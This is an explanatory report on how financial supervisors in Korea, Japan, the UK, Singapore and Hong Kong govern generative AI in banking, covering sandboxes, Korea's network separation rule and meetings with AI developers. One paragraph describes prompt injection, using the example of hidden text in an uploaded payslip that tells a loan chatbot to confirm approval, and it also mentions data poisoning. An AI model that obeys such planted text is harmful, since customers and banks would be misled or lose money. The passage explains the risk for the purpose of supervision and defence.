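# How financial regulators test and govern generative AI in banking and securities

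## What financial supervisors do and what generative AI changes

Financial supervisors are public authorities that oversee banks, insurers, securities firms and payment companies. They license firms, apply the rules, inspect the books and penalise breaches. Over the past few years they have had to extend this work to generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. Most of this software relies on a large model from an outside company, the AI developer, which usually holds no banking licence.

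A bank might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans, such as which ones they could apply for, what interest they would pay and what it costs to repay early. It would pay a developer for access to a model rather than train its own, add its product documents and some instructions, and put the result in its app. Korean banks already go further. In *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁*, the journalist 류 (2026) describes services that talk to customers by phone and bring up the right screen on their smartphones during the call. Banks are also adopting AI agents, which carry out steps by themselves. In *챗봇 저물고 'AI 에이전트' 개막···은행권 AX 현주소는*, 김 (2026) lists money transfers and loan screening among the tasks these agents are automating.

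### Prudential and conduct supervision

Prudential supervisors assess whether a firm is sound, meaning that it can absorb losses and repay its depositors. The *Report on the Monitoring and Analysis of Deposit-Taking Financial Institutions* (2026), from Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), lists what this involves in practice. In the year to June 2026, FSA staff looked at deposits after a rise in interest rates, property lending while property prices climbed, securities holdings, money placed with overseas funds, governance and internal controls, and the introduction of Basel III, the international standard for bank capital. Of these, a loan chatbot matters mainly to internal controls, because a bank that cannot account for the answers its systems give people has a weakness there.

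Conduct supervision covers how a firm treats its customers and the markets, including whether it describes loans honestly, recommends products that suit the buyer, and handles complaints properly. Most of the problems a chatbot can cause are conduct problems. The United Kingdom splits prudential and conduct supervision between the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

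Korea divides the work differently. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) makes policy and rules and decides on exemptions. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) examines firms on both prudential and conduct matters. The Financial Security Institute (FSI) gives the sector technical security support and is not a regulator in the ordinary sense. Shinhan Bank, for example, uses an OpenAI model to help screen export bills of exchange, the documents through which exporters claim payment from foreign buyers. According to Digital Today, the FSC admitted the service to its exemption scheme in April 2025, and the bank launched it after the FSI completed a security review in November. The FSI's technical role is growing. *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the FSI has built a ten-criterion evaluation of financial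 AI, which covers hallucinations, bias and security threats among other things, and plans to run it in full from 2027.

### The supervisor's tools, from softest to hardest

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Nobody | A firm cannot safely rely on a remark made in the room |
| Guidance | Nobody in law, though examiners judge firms by it | A firm may depart from it and argue its case |
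| No-action letter (a written promise not to penalise a described activity) | The regulator that wrote it, while the firm keeps to the conditions | Other authorities, courts, and customers who sue |
| Sandbox exemption | The regulator and one firm, for one service and a limited time | Every rule not on the list of exemptions; every competitor |
| Binding rule | All firms within its scope | Companies outside the scope; conduct nobody foresaw |
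| Examination | The firm, which must open its records and answer questions | Whatever the examiners did not look at |
| Sanction | The firm or executive at fault | Harm that has already happened |

Meetings bind nobody, but supervisors use them to learn what firms are doing and which rules confuse them. The FSA (金融庁 in Japanese) opened a public-private AI forum in June 2025 and invited financial firms, AI model developers, academics and foreign authorities. According to 金融庁's *事務局説明資料* (2025), the briefing for the first session, the forum aims to clarify how existing rules apply so that the agency could later offer safe harbours, which are assurances that a firm acting in a described way is within the rules. Sometimes a meeting leads to a measure within days. On 22 May 2026, the FSC met the security chiefs of major financial companies and discussed easing network separation, the Korean requirement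 to cut a firm's internal systems off from the internet. Three days later, the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) announced the change.

Korea's AI guidelines for the financial sector, in force since 22 June 2026, are a good example of guidance. The FSC (2026) calls them self-regulatory. They contain seven principles, on governance, compliance with the law, the use of AI only as an aid under human supervision, credible data and models, financial stability, good faith towards consumers, and security. Each firm applies them at its own discretion, according to its resources and the risk of the service. The exception is "high-impact" AI, a category in Korea's general AI law, the Framework Act. Firms must meet that law's requirements for high-impact AI even where the guidelines leave them a choice. The FSS also supplies a risk management framework, and the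 FSI a security guidebook. Guidance like this can affect firms even though it is voluntary. US bank examiners, for example, long judged banks by guidance on model risk, the danger that a model is wrong or that people use it wrongly, although that guidance was not law.

The word "sandbox" has two meanings. In Korea, it means that the FSC suspends a specific rule for a specific service, with conditions, through an "innovative financial service" designation. In the AI programmes of the UK and Hong Kong, it mainly means a place to test while the rules still apply.

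In practice supervisors use several tools at once, and firms take meetings and self-checks seriously because inspections and sanctions can follow. On 9 September 2026 the FSS called in the chief information security officers of 16 major financial companies to discuss AI-assisted hacking. The meeting took place during a July-to-November programme in which the whole sector was to check and correct its own basic IT controls. 임 (2026) reports in *금감원, AI 해킹 대비 부실 금융사 현장점검⋯"대규모 사고 엄중 조치"* that firms that respond poorly face on-site checks and interviews with their management. The FSS will consider lighter sanctions for a minor incident if the firm had made the corrections in earnest, and it promises severe action if a firm made only a token effort and then suffered a large breach. The meeting was about security, but the same sequence of self-checks, inspections and sanctions would also work for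 chatbots.

These tools ordinarily reach the licensed firm, not its AI developer. A supervisor can tell a bank to get certain promises from the developer, or not to use the model at all, but it usually cannot examine the model at the developer's offices.

### Technology-neutral rules

Most financial rules apply to an activity, whatever tool a firm uses for it. A bank must state a loan's interest rate correctly whether the statement comes from a clerk, a leaflet or a chatbot. Regulators call such rules technology-neutral. They do not go out of date with each new product, and a firm cannot escape a duty by handing the work to software. Kwon Dae-young, the FSC's vice chairman, endorsed this approach in June 2026 when he asked for a framework "without any special advantage or disadvantage attached to the use of AI", according to the FSC's summary of his remarks.

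Firms tend to support this approach. At roundtables the PRA held in late 2025, newer banks, large international banks and insurers broadly backed the existing rules and saw no immediate need for AI-specific ones, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Their support is weak evidence that customers are well served, because these firms would have to carry any new duties. It also doesn't mean that they find the rules clear. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 69% of financial firms and 79% of regulators ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority.

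A rule can be neutral in its wording and still depend on a person doing the job. If the law requires a salesperson to explain a loan and make sure the customer has understood, it is unclear who the salesperson is when software does the explaining. The FSC acknowledged this problem on 1 December 2026. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) describes its new plan, which starts from the view that Korea's rules on electronic transactions and consumer protection were designed around human conduct and do not fully cover an AI that recommends a product or executes a transaction. The FSC intends to write standards of conduct that apply the existing sales principles to AI services, define what authority an AI may hold, and create licence categories where none fits, such as one for businesses that pass on payment instructions. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, presented this as a redesign of the regulatory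 framework and not simply a loosening of it. The plan goes somewhat beyond neutrality as the UK firms understood it, although the duties to the customer do not change.

### Where generative AI strains the rules

Older banking software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so an examiner who enters a loan applicant's details into a conventional credit-scoring formula twice will get the same score twice. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, calculating probabilities for what might come next and normally choosing partly by chance, so two customers who ask the same question may get different answers. Testing therefore gives an estimate of how often the model is wrong. Suppose a loan chatbot gives a wrong answer once in a thousand, at random. A tester who asks it 100 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors (0.999 to the power of 100), and would need to ask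 roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day, it would give the public about ten wrong answers daily.

The errors are also hard to spot, because a model states an invented early repayment fee in the same assured, grammatical prose as the real one. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms and 70% of regulators named such inventions, known as hallucinations, together with unreliable outputs generally, as a risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, addressed the consequences for testing in draft guidelines of November 2025. According to Siew (2025), in *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector*, MAS reasoned that generative AI is harder to evaluate and explain because its inputs and outputs are free-form and there are few established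 techniques, and that the varied and often opaque data behind it may lead to unfair outcomes for customers.

A bank that uses another company's model doesn't control when that model changes. It can test a chatbot thoroughly in March and find in June that the developer has updated or withdrawn the model, so the March results no longer apply. Approval procedures that examine a service only once, before launch, handle such changes badly. The FSC has had to adjust its own procedures. *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 it simplified the steps for firms whose approved services switch to a different generative model. *AI 확산하는 금융권, "사전 승인에서 상시 검증으로 전환해야"* (박, 2026) reports a call to go further and replace prior approval with continuous checking, made at a National Assembly forum that Korea's fintech industry association held that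 June. A fintech association has an obvious interest in fewer approvals, but the argument is sound provided someone actually does the checking.

Many banks also rely on the same few developers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35% (firms use several suppliers). Supervisors traditionally assess each firm separately, so fifty banks could each pass even though a flaw or outage in one model would affect them all. Regulators are more concerned about this concentration than the industry is (43% versus 28%). The FSC's December plan lists a related danger, herding, in which many AI systems push customers or markets in the same direction at once.

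The last strain comes from outsiders, who can hide commands in ordinary-looking material. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's text in one stream, and no fully reliable barrier separates the two. An uploaded payslip, for example, could contain invisible text telling the chatbot to confirm that the loan is approved. MAS lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks, along with data poisoning, which is the planting of corrupt material in what a model learns from. Prompt injection can make a chatbot that only talks give a false statement or perhaps leak information, and it could cause an agent with the power to order payments to lose money.

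### How many firms use it

The FSS put the average at 6.9 AI services per financial firm in October 2026, up 24% in a year, with growing use in the back office, according to 이 (2026), in *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"*. The average is given without the number or type of firms it covers, so a few large banks with dozens of services each could account for much of it. "AI services" is also a wider term than generative AI.

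A Bank of Japan survey published in August 2026 has a clearer base, with 150 financial institutions. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* reports that around 80% were already using generative AI and more than 90% were using or trying it. Most respondents called the technology usable but in need of improvement. The Cambridge survey, whose 628 respondents included 352 financial firms, put adoption at 71% for generative AI and 52% for agents, including pilots. Customer support, the category that includes the loan chatbot, had reached at least the pilot stage at 74% of firms.

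British surveys show how much these figures depend on which firms respond. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, found that 75% of firms used some kind of AI; Tech Monitor gives the sample as 118 firms. A government survey from early 2025 found 21%. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which cites both, notes that the lower figure covers finance and real estate together, and that across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The claim that most banks use AI is therefore fair for sizeable banks but poorly supported for the country's brokers and lenders as a whole.

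### Three questions about the loan chatbot

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether she can repay her loan early without a fee, and it wrongly answers that she can. She signs the contract, repays after a year, and the bank charges her the fee stated in it.

The supervisor first asks whether the model was good enough for the job, including what error rate the bank had found, on which questions, and whether anyone tested again after the developer's last update. The second question is whether the customer had protection when the model failed, including whether she knew she was talking to a machine, could have reached a person, and will get her money back. The third is who is responsible, which may include the bank, the employee in charge of the chatbot and the AI developer. Song Min-kyu, vice president of the Korea Institute of Finance, made much the same points at a Seoul conference in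 November 2026, when he asked the industry to prevent wrong product recommendations and information leaks and to make responsibility for accidents clear, according to the newspaper 전자신문's *송민규 한국금융연구원 부원장 “금융 AI, 소비자 신뢰 확보해야”* (2026).

There is least agreement on the third question. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026), Korea's June guidelines give final responsibility for decisions to employees, not the AI. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and contain little about the developer. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm. Only 18% of the firms agreed, and the largest group, 35%, preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

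## Holding meetings between supervisors, financial firms and AI developers

Disagreements like this one usually come up in meetings before anyone drafts a rule. The meetings take four main forms. A standing council meets repeatedly, and its working groups prepare papers between sessions. A one-off industry meeting brings firms together for a few hours to hear about a policy and respond to it. In a joint drafting group, a supervisor leads firms in writing a document together. A supervisor may also arrange directly with an AI developer to use its model or to let financial firms try it.

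### How a remark becomes guidance or an exemption

A supervisor chooses whom to invite based on what it wants from them. On 10 June 2026 the FSC's chairman met the chief executives of Korea's five major financial holding companies to discuss AI-related hacking and phone scams, according to the FSC (2026). Chief executives can commit money and staff, but few would know why a chatbot had misquoted a fee. People closer to such problems attend the FSS's twice-yearly workshop on internal controls. AI was a main topic at the session for the first half of 2026, according to Herald Business' *Workshop draws over 170 officials from 8 banking groups, 20 banks* (2026).

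If the bank with the loan chatbot attends such a meeting, officials will probably ask what it wants to build and which rule is in the way. The bank will want to know whether telling a customer which loans she could apply for counts as recommending a product, with all the duties that follow. An official might reply that it probably doesn't, but that gives the bank little assurance, because the official may move to another post and an examiner who visits two years later may read the rule differently. The bank needs a written answer from an office with the authority to give one.

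In Korea it could try the helpdesk that the FSC promised alongside its June 2026 AI guidelines, although the FSC described this only as quick help with AI-related problems. A no-action letter would be safer, but it is much narrower than a remark at a meeting. At its May 2026 meeting with security chiefs and outside experts, the FSC discussed promoting AI for both cyber defence and new financial services. The FSS no-action letter that followed does not cover the loan chatbot. It applies only to firms that won places in a security test, and lets them connect certain systems directly to outside AI and security services for one year from their selection. The firms must apply substitute controls, and each service must hold at least one recognised cloud security certificate.

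The easing of network separation was announced three days after the May meeting, which was hardly enough time to draft it. Officials had probably written most of the measures beforehand and used the meeting to hear reactions. A firm that wants to shape a policy usually has to give its views before such a meeting.

### Korea's AI council and the meetings that followed

Korean financial firms raised their concerns with the FSC before it opened its financial-sector AI council. In separate meetings in February 2024, investment firms, banks and insurers told it about their difficulties with network separation, the shortage of good data and the need for AI governance. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Launches 'Financial Sector AI Council'* reports that Kim So-young, then the FSC's vice chairman, opened the council on 28 March and said it would take up matters that would promote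 generative AI in finance. An FSI official explained the problems with network separation and with rules on keeping data in the country, and an official from the Credit Information Service, which holds borrowers' records, spoke about training data. A manager from Shinhan Bank found it encouraging that the authorities understood the firms' difficulties. Park Hae-sik of the Korea Institute of Finance expected lower costs and better internal controls, but he also wanted the council to discuss safety. Working groups of AI experts and industry representatives were to start immediately.

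The results came on 12 December 2024, at a council meeting of officials, researchers and financial companies. FSC's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting of AI council in financial sector* (2024) lists infrastructure for using AI, a supply of financial big data and changes to the sector's AI guidelines. The last two items directly address complaints from February. The process was still slow, as the revised guidelines took effect in June 2026, about 28 months after firms raised governance in February 2024.

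The FSC presented those guidelines at a one-off meeting on 18 June 2026, chaired by vice chairman Kwon Dae-young. The guests came from financial holding companies, card companies, electronic financial service providers, related organisations and research institutions. They had little chance to change the guidelines, which took effect four days later. The FSC said it would instead draw on their suggestions to review which rules needed reform, how to manage AI risks and how to run trials of AI agents. It gave this work to a dedicated task force, as The Asia Business Daily reports.

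The FSC's public summary of the June meeting covers Kwon's remarks at length but not what any firm said, so outsiders cannot tell who made which suggestion or whether anyone objected.

On 1 December the FSC presented its wider plan for AI in finance at another meeting. A public-private task force under the vice chairman was reportedly to begin work that month, with five subgroups on regulatory reform, AI conduct standards, risk management, security and the sandbox. The subgroup on conduct standards is the most relevant to the loan chatbot.

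### Do AI developers attend?

Korean financial supervisors have mostly met AI developers' customers rather than the developers themselves. The published accounts of the FSC's council and its 2026 meetings do not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Naver, the Korean internet company, among the guests. However, the accounts are too vague to rule out that some of these companies attended. "Electronic financial service providers" could include Naver's payments business, and the experts at the May meeting could have worked for any of the companies. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) also names no developers among the members of the task force that is to draft a replacement for network separation. It lists the financial authorities, the science ministry, the intelligence service, the FSI, private-sector experts and financial executives.

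The FSC has invited a wider group in the past. A working group it set up in 2020 included specialist AI companies as well as fintechs, financial institutions and academics, according to Cho, in *First Meeting of Financial AI Activation Working Group*. The group predates the current generation of large models, so its AI companies may not be the ones whose models banks now use.

The FSS has had more direct contact with developers. On 15 March 2024 it held a seminar for about 250 financial executives in charge of AI, and one speaker was an executive director of LG AI Research, which trains its own models. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Supervisory Service Hosts Seminar* reports his forecast that generative AI running on a firm's own premises would become very important because it has security advantages over models in the cloud. He may well be right, particularly under network separation,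 but his company builds models and has an interest in what potential buyers believe about them. The FSS balanced the programme somewhat by inviting Kwon Tae-kyung, a professor at Yonsei University, who described seven major security threats to language models. Managers from KB Financial Group, Shinhan Card and Kyobo Life described their systems; Shinhan Card alone was running more than 170 AI models. The FSS promised to identify obstacles to innovation and to review how it supervises risks such as information leaks, but it announced no decision on either.

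Less than three weeks later, on 3 April, the FSS's then governor, Lee Bok-hyun, and Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is normally not binding. According to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Utilization in Financial Supervision' FSC and Naver Join Hands*, the FSS planned to explore using Naver's technology, including its language model HyperCLOVA X, in supervision, and the two would cooperate on research into AI in finance. Choi offered to keep helping the FSS build customised AI and said that Naver's AI was spreading in the financial sector, which means that Naver sells to the firms the FSS examines. The FSS also supervised Naver's payment subsidiary.

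The arrangement gives the FSS technical knowledge that it would struggle to hire for. It could also make an examiner reluctant to criticise a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model as the examiner's own software. An agreement to explore uses is weak evidence that this is happening, but the risk would grow if the FSS came to depend on Naver for its daily work.

In May 2026, Anthropic's global head of policy held a roundtable with Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, AI safety institute and internet security agency. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) names no financial authority among the participants. The ministry wanted information about security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model could expose. PYMNTS reports that the same worry led the US Treasury secretary to call in Wall Street banks. The science ministry also sits on the task force for network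 separation, so it may pass some of what Anthropic said to the FSC.

Supervisors can learn only so much from meeting financial firms alone, because the firms often don't know enough about the AI they have bought. Herald Business' *Fintech Industry Association holds first 'AI financial regulation' forum* reports that only 10% of financial firms develop their own AI models, 33% depend entirely on outside vendors for cloud services and other core components, and 46% cannot fully track their own use of AI. The bank can tell the FSS how often its loan chatbot got a fee wrong in tests, but it can only pass on what the developer has told it about the training data or the date of the next update.

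### Forums, drafting groups and workshops elsewhere

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) has included AI developers in its public-private forum from the start, so officials there can ask the company that trained a model about it. The forum also gave the industry a place to respond to the discussion paper on AI that the FSA had published in March 2025.

The Bank of England and the FCA had begun earlier, with an AI Public-Private Forum whose members came from finance, technology companies and academia. It first met in October 2020, published minutes of its meetings and issued a final report in February 2022. In October 2022, the regulators published a discussion paper that asked people outside the forum many of the same questions. They summarised the replies a year later and proposed no new rules. The process was slow, but lenders without a seat on the forum could read what members had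 said and respond in writing. The forum's successor, the AI Consortium, began work in 2025.

In Singapore, 24 firms drafted a toolkit on managing AI risk through Project MindForge, which MAS leads. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes the toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026, as a handbook with a supplement of case studies from financial institutions. The handbook's four sections correspond to guidelines that MAS had proposed separately. MAS was still reviewing responses to its public consultation on those guidelines when it published the toolkit.

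Firms that run these systems every day are likely to write more practical advice than officials would, but they are also likely to describe what they already do. An examiner may then compare a small lender that took no part with a large bank's procedures, especially as the consortium's handbook will be updated to reflect what MAS expects. MAS's public consultation on the guidelines themselves at least gives that lender a chance to object.

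The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks there, uses meetings to set up tests. In April 2025 it added a series of workshops, called the Collaboratory, to the generative AI sandbox it runs with the technology hub Cyberport. In the workshops, banks and technology providers start with a problem and work out a specific use of AI to address it, which a bank can then try in the sandbox. The HKMA (2025) planned one workshop on deepfake scams for technology firms, digital banks and small and medium-sized banks. A bank whose loan chatbot invents fees could also bring that problem to a workshop and leave with a supplier and a plan for a trial. The weakness is that the people proposing solutions also sell them, so the trial has to be one that the product can fail.

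At a symposium for more than 500 practitioners in October 2025, the HKMA (2025) also shared a report on its first group of trials, with technical lessons on adapting models and adding safeguards. It showed a pilot chatbot, which it had built with Amazon Web Services to answer questions from a fixed body of sandbox material. The HKMA thus partnered with a company that sells technology to banks, as the FSS did with Naver.

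### How Anthropic came to supply an FCA programme

The FCA's arrangement with Anthropic grew out of an earlier one with the chipmaker Nvidia. British financial regulators had traditionally been neutral about technology. PwC's *Tech-positive in practice* (2025) describes a shift at the FCA, whose March 2025 strategy set out an "increasingly tech-positive" approach while the government was pressing for growth. On 9 June 2025 the FCA announced its partnership with Nvidia, which led to the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms at an early stage can experiment with AI. Nvidia provided computing power and software to the first group of participants, on a platform from the technology company NayaOne.

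Applications for a second group opened on 5 May 2026 and closed on 1 June, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*. The FCA received 199 applications, up from 132 for the first group, and accepted 21 organisations, including the insurer and pension provider Scottish Widows, the payments company TrueLayer and the debt charity Money Advice Trust. The programme began on 13 July with a new supplier, Anthropic, which the FCA said would give participants access to its Claude models, including Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office tasks. Some participants are working on payments made by AI agents, others on detecting fraud or helping customers whom banks serve badly. GRIP's *FCA announces Claude access for regulatory sandbox participants* notes that the announcement came only weeks after the FCA had warned firms about agents. A controlled trial is a sensible way to find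 out whether that warning was justified.

Participants get a leading model and can build prototypes faster. The FCA gets a more attractive programme and an early look at what firms want to do. It can also cite the programme as support for economic growth, which it stressed in the announcement. Anthropic gets 21 organisations building on its product and the prestige of working with a regulator. Access ends on 31 December 2026, and participants that want to continue will then have to pay for Claude themselves or adapt their prototypes to another model. Adapting may be easy for a simple chatbot, but it takes more work for a system that the firm has tuned and tested for one model.

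The FCA has a potential conflict of interest because it has to judge whether firms use models like Claude safely, while the success of its own programme depends partly on Claude working well. The FCA does not license Anthropic, which lessens the problem. However, the Treasury can designate an important supplier as a "critical third party", and the FCA would then help to oversee that supplier's services to financial firms. The FCA did not say in its announcement how it chose Anthropic, whether other developers could have made an offer, who pays for the access or how it will keep the arrangement separate from its supervisory decisions.

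There is no evidence that the arrangement has changed any decision. The FCA's policy of relying on existing rules rather than adding new ones for AI predates the arrangement, so Anthropic's support can't explain it. *How FCA could help tackle third-party risk in AI*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, presents making firms less dependent on suppliers as one of the sandbox's purposes. This was easier to believe when the sandbox mainly offered computing power, which a firm can use to run or adapt a model of its choice. Adding access to one developer's commercial model works against that purpose, though the FCA did not say that participants must use Claude.

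### Regulatory capture and how to limit it

Critics of close contact between supervisors and industry worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971: a favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms and costs each customer only a little, so only the firms organise. For example, a loan chatbot might save a bank much of the cost of a call centre, while a customer who gets a wrong answer might lose one early repayment fee and is unlikely to seek a seat on a council because of it.

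Parts of the Korean record fit this account. Firms complained about network separation in February 2024, and the authorities now plan to phase it out. No consumer group appears on the published attendance lists. But the firms may have been right about the rule, which dates from 2013, well before banks wanted to use large models in the cloud. The FSC has also done more than grant requests. Its December 2026 plan includes safety evaluations of AI models, constant monitoring of them in use and a manual for handling accidents, as 도 reports. Firms had not raised any of these when they described their difficulties in 2024. Capture is therefore a real risk here, but there is little evidence for it.

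The dominance of large firms is easier to show. The FSC's chairman met five financial groups in June, and small and midsize firms could not at first apply for the emergency relaxation of network separation. The FSC opened applications to them in September, according to Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026). Trade associations can speak for firms that are not invited to meetings, and their IT executives did attend the FSS's security meeting that month, as 임 notes. But an association tends to present an agreed position, which can leave out a small lender's particular trouble with its supplier. The FCA has planned a separate roundtable with smaller firms about their difficulties in adopting AI. Open calls for participants, like the one for the Supercharged Sandbox, also help if the supervisor explains how it chose among the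 applicants.

Publishing minutes puts officials' assurances to firms on record. If an official tells one bank that its chatbot doesn't count as a salesperson, all other banks and the customers' lawyers should be able to read that. But firms say less about their failures when competitors will read about them. A supervisor can avoid this problem by publishing the questions and its answers without naming the firms. It can also collect lessons from many firms in one document, as the FCA (2026) promised to do with a report on good and poor practice in AI.

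Supervisors who rely on a developer's account of its own product need a way to check it, and they can start by using the technology themselves. The FSS now lets its staff use generative AI at work, following the FSC, and Edaily's *챗GPT 써도 됩니다”…금감원 직원들도 업무 중 생성형 AI 활용* (2026) reports that the FSS governor, Lee Chan-jin, is known for favouring Claude. Staff who have seen a model invent a fact will ask a bank better questions, but they learn little from everyday use about how often it would misquote a loan fee to the public. They could learn more by inviting several developers to supply models for a test programme. Participants could put the same thousand loan questions to each model and compare the errors, which would show whether a fault was specific to one product or common to the technology.

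## Getting a sandbox exemption for a generative AI service in Korea

A Korean bank that wants to build its loan chatbot on an outside developer's model must first ask the FSC for an exemption from the network separation rule, which forbids the bank from connecting to the model.

### The network separation rule of 2013

At about 2 p.m. on 20 March 2013, computer networks failed at several Korean banks, including Nonghyup, Shinhan and Cheju. According to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Response to Cyberattack on Bank Servers* (2013), investigators presumed that malicious code had spread through servers. The banks were working again by 11 a.m. the next day, except for some Nonghyup branches. The attackers also hit three television networks. The Washington Times (2013) reported officials' estimate that the attack had wiped as many as 32,000 computers and put cash machines and online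 banking out of service for a day or more.

The network separation rule took effect that September (The Korea Times, 2024). If a clerk opens an infected email on a computer with no connection to the bank's ledger, the infection should not reach the ledger. The rule is in Article 15 of the Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations, and two of its provisions matter for AI. One covers the computers staff use for internal work, such as laptops, and the other covers information processing systems, such as servers, according to a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Kim & Chang, *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용*. A customer chatbot that draws on the bank's own systems falls under the server provision.

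Most generative AI runs on the developer's computers, so to answer a question about early repayment, the chatbot has to send the customer's words, and usually some of the bank's loan documents, over the internet. Asia Economy's *Generative AI, Only Allowed for Specific Services?* reports that the authorities told firms at a briefing that any service needing an exception to the rule needs approval, even if it handles no personal credit information. The bank could avoid the rule by running a model on its own servers with no outside connection, but it would then have to buy and maintain the hardware, and it would lose access to models that developers offer only over the internet.

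Some critics of the network separation rule had a commercial interest in changing it. Access Partnership (2024), in a report for a cloud industry association, argued that the rule went against a worldwide move to cloud computing. But Chambers' *FSC Unveils Network Separation Improvement Roadmap*, by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, also describes a growing view that the rule was outdated, too restrictive and peculiar to Korea. Few people disputed that the rule had kept some hackers out, but the FSC itself had come to think it caused inefficiency and hindered research.

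### The roadmap of August 2024

On 13 August 2024 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) published a roadmap for relaxing the network separation rule. It left the rule in force and made exceptions through the sandbox, one service at a time. The commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) attributes this approach to the fact that officials had designed the whole system of financial data security around closed internal networks. They wanted to loosen it in stages and require safeguards for each service until firms could manage their own security.

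In the first stage, firms could apply to use generative AI with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifying details so that nobody can tell whose records they are without further information. The FSC also allowed wider use of internet-based office software and promised easier conditions for research and development. If the early exemptions went well, it would let firms handle credit data that had not been pseudonymised, under stricter safeguards. The Lee & Ko lawyers thought this second stage might begin as early as 2025. However, *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026), also from Lee & Ko, still describes exemptions for pseudonymised data only.

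In the long run, the FSC wants to replace detailed security rules with principles. Each firm would assess its own risks and choose its own controls, and would face stricter compensation requirements and penalties if those controls failed.

### From application to launch

The sandbox is based on the Financial Innovation Support Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2018 and which took effect in April 2019. Ahn, Lee and Choi, in *South Korea*, count 34 finance-related laws from which the FSC can grant exemptions.

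The bank applies through the sandbox website during a regular application window. Kim (2026) reports that the window for the second quarter of 2026 closed on 30 June, and that the Korea Fintech Support Center helps firms with the process. The applicant must be a financial company operating under Korean law or another company with a business presence in Korea. A foreign AI developer without such a presence therefore cannot apply, and the bank must apply instead. The bank must also submit plans for protecting consumers and managing risk.

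A committee of up to 25 people, led by the FSC's chairman, reviews the application. Its members include specialists in finance, technology, law and consumer protection. They consider whether the service is new enough, whether it benefits consumers, whether the bank can keep it running and whether the applicant mainly wants to escape a rule. Other relevant authorities have 30 days to respond.

The FSS and FSI advise the bank on its security measures and point out weaknesses. They might ask how the bank will stop the chatbot's server from reaching anything on the internet except the model.

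If the FSC agrees, it designates the chatbot an innovative financial service and lists the conditions. Before the bank can open it to customers, the FSS and FSI must check that the promised security measures are in place. Once the service has started, the bank reports this to the authorities. Shinhan Bank's export-bill service did not pass the security check until seven months after its designation.

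After the launch, the FSC can order the bank to correct a problem that nobody foresaw, and it can revoke the designation if the service harms consumers or disrupts the market. If the woman whom the chatbot misinformed about her repayment fee sues the bank, the bank has to prove that it did not act intentionally or negligently, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Innovation Support Act Passed in the National Assembly* (2018). Normally, she would have to prove that the bank was at fault.

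### How long an exemption lasts and how it ends

A designation lasts up to two years. The FSC can extend it once, by up to two more years, if the bank asks at least three months before it expires. Since July 2021, a firm can also ask the authorities to change the underlying rule. If they agree, the exemption can continue for up to 18 more months while they make the change (Financial Services Commission, *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services*, 2021). An exemption can therefore last at most five and a half years.

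A startup can leave the sandbox by obtaining a full licence. A bank already has one, so the future of the loan chatbot depends on the network separation rule. If that rule still applies when the exemption expires, the bank must shut the chatbot down or move it to a model on its own servers.

Fractional trading of foreign shares shows how a rule change can end the need for an exemption. SK Securities asked for a change in the law, and the authorities are preparing amendments that would let the Korea Securities Depository and 18 securities firms offer this trading without an exemption (도, 2026, *금융위, 중고거래 카드결제·공동대출 등 혁신금융 24건 신규 지정*).

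Network separation may go the same way. Park reports that the task force drafting a replacement is due to finish its plan by the first quarter of 2027. The first generative AI services received their designations in November 2024, so an extension would carry them to November 2028, which leaves the FSC some time to turn the plan into rules.

### Conditions on credit data and foreign developers

Pseudonymising a record takes more than deleting the name, because the remaining details could still identify someone, such as a 43-year-old dentist with three mortgages in a small town. At their briefing, the authorities told firms to follow the Credit Information Act, which means choosing a method and level of pseudonymisation that suit the purpose, reviewing whether the pseudonymisation is adequate, and managing the data afterwards.

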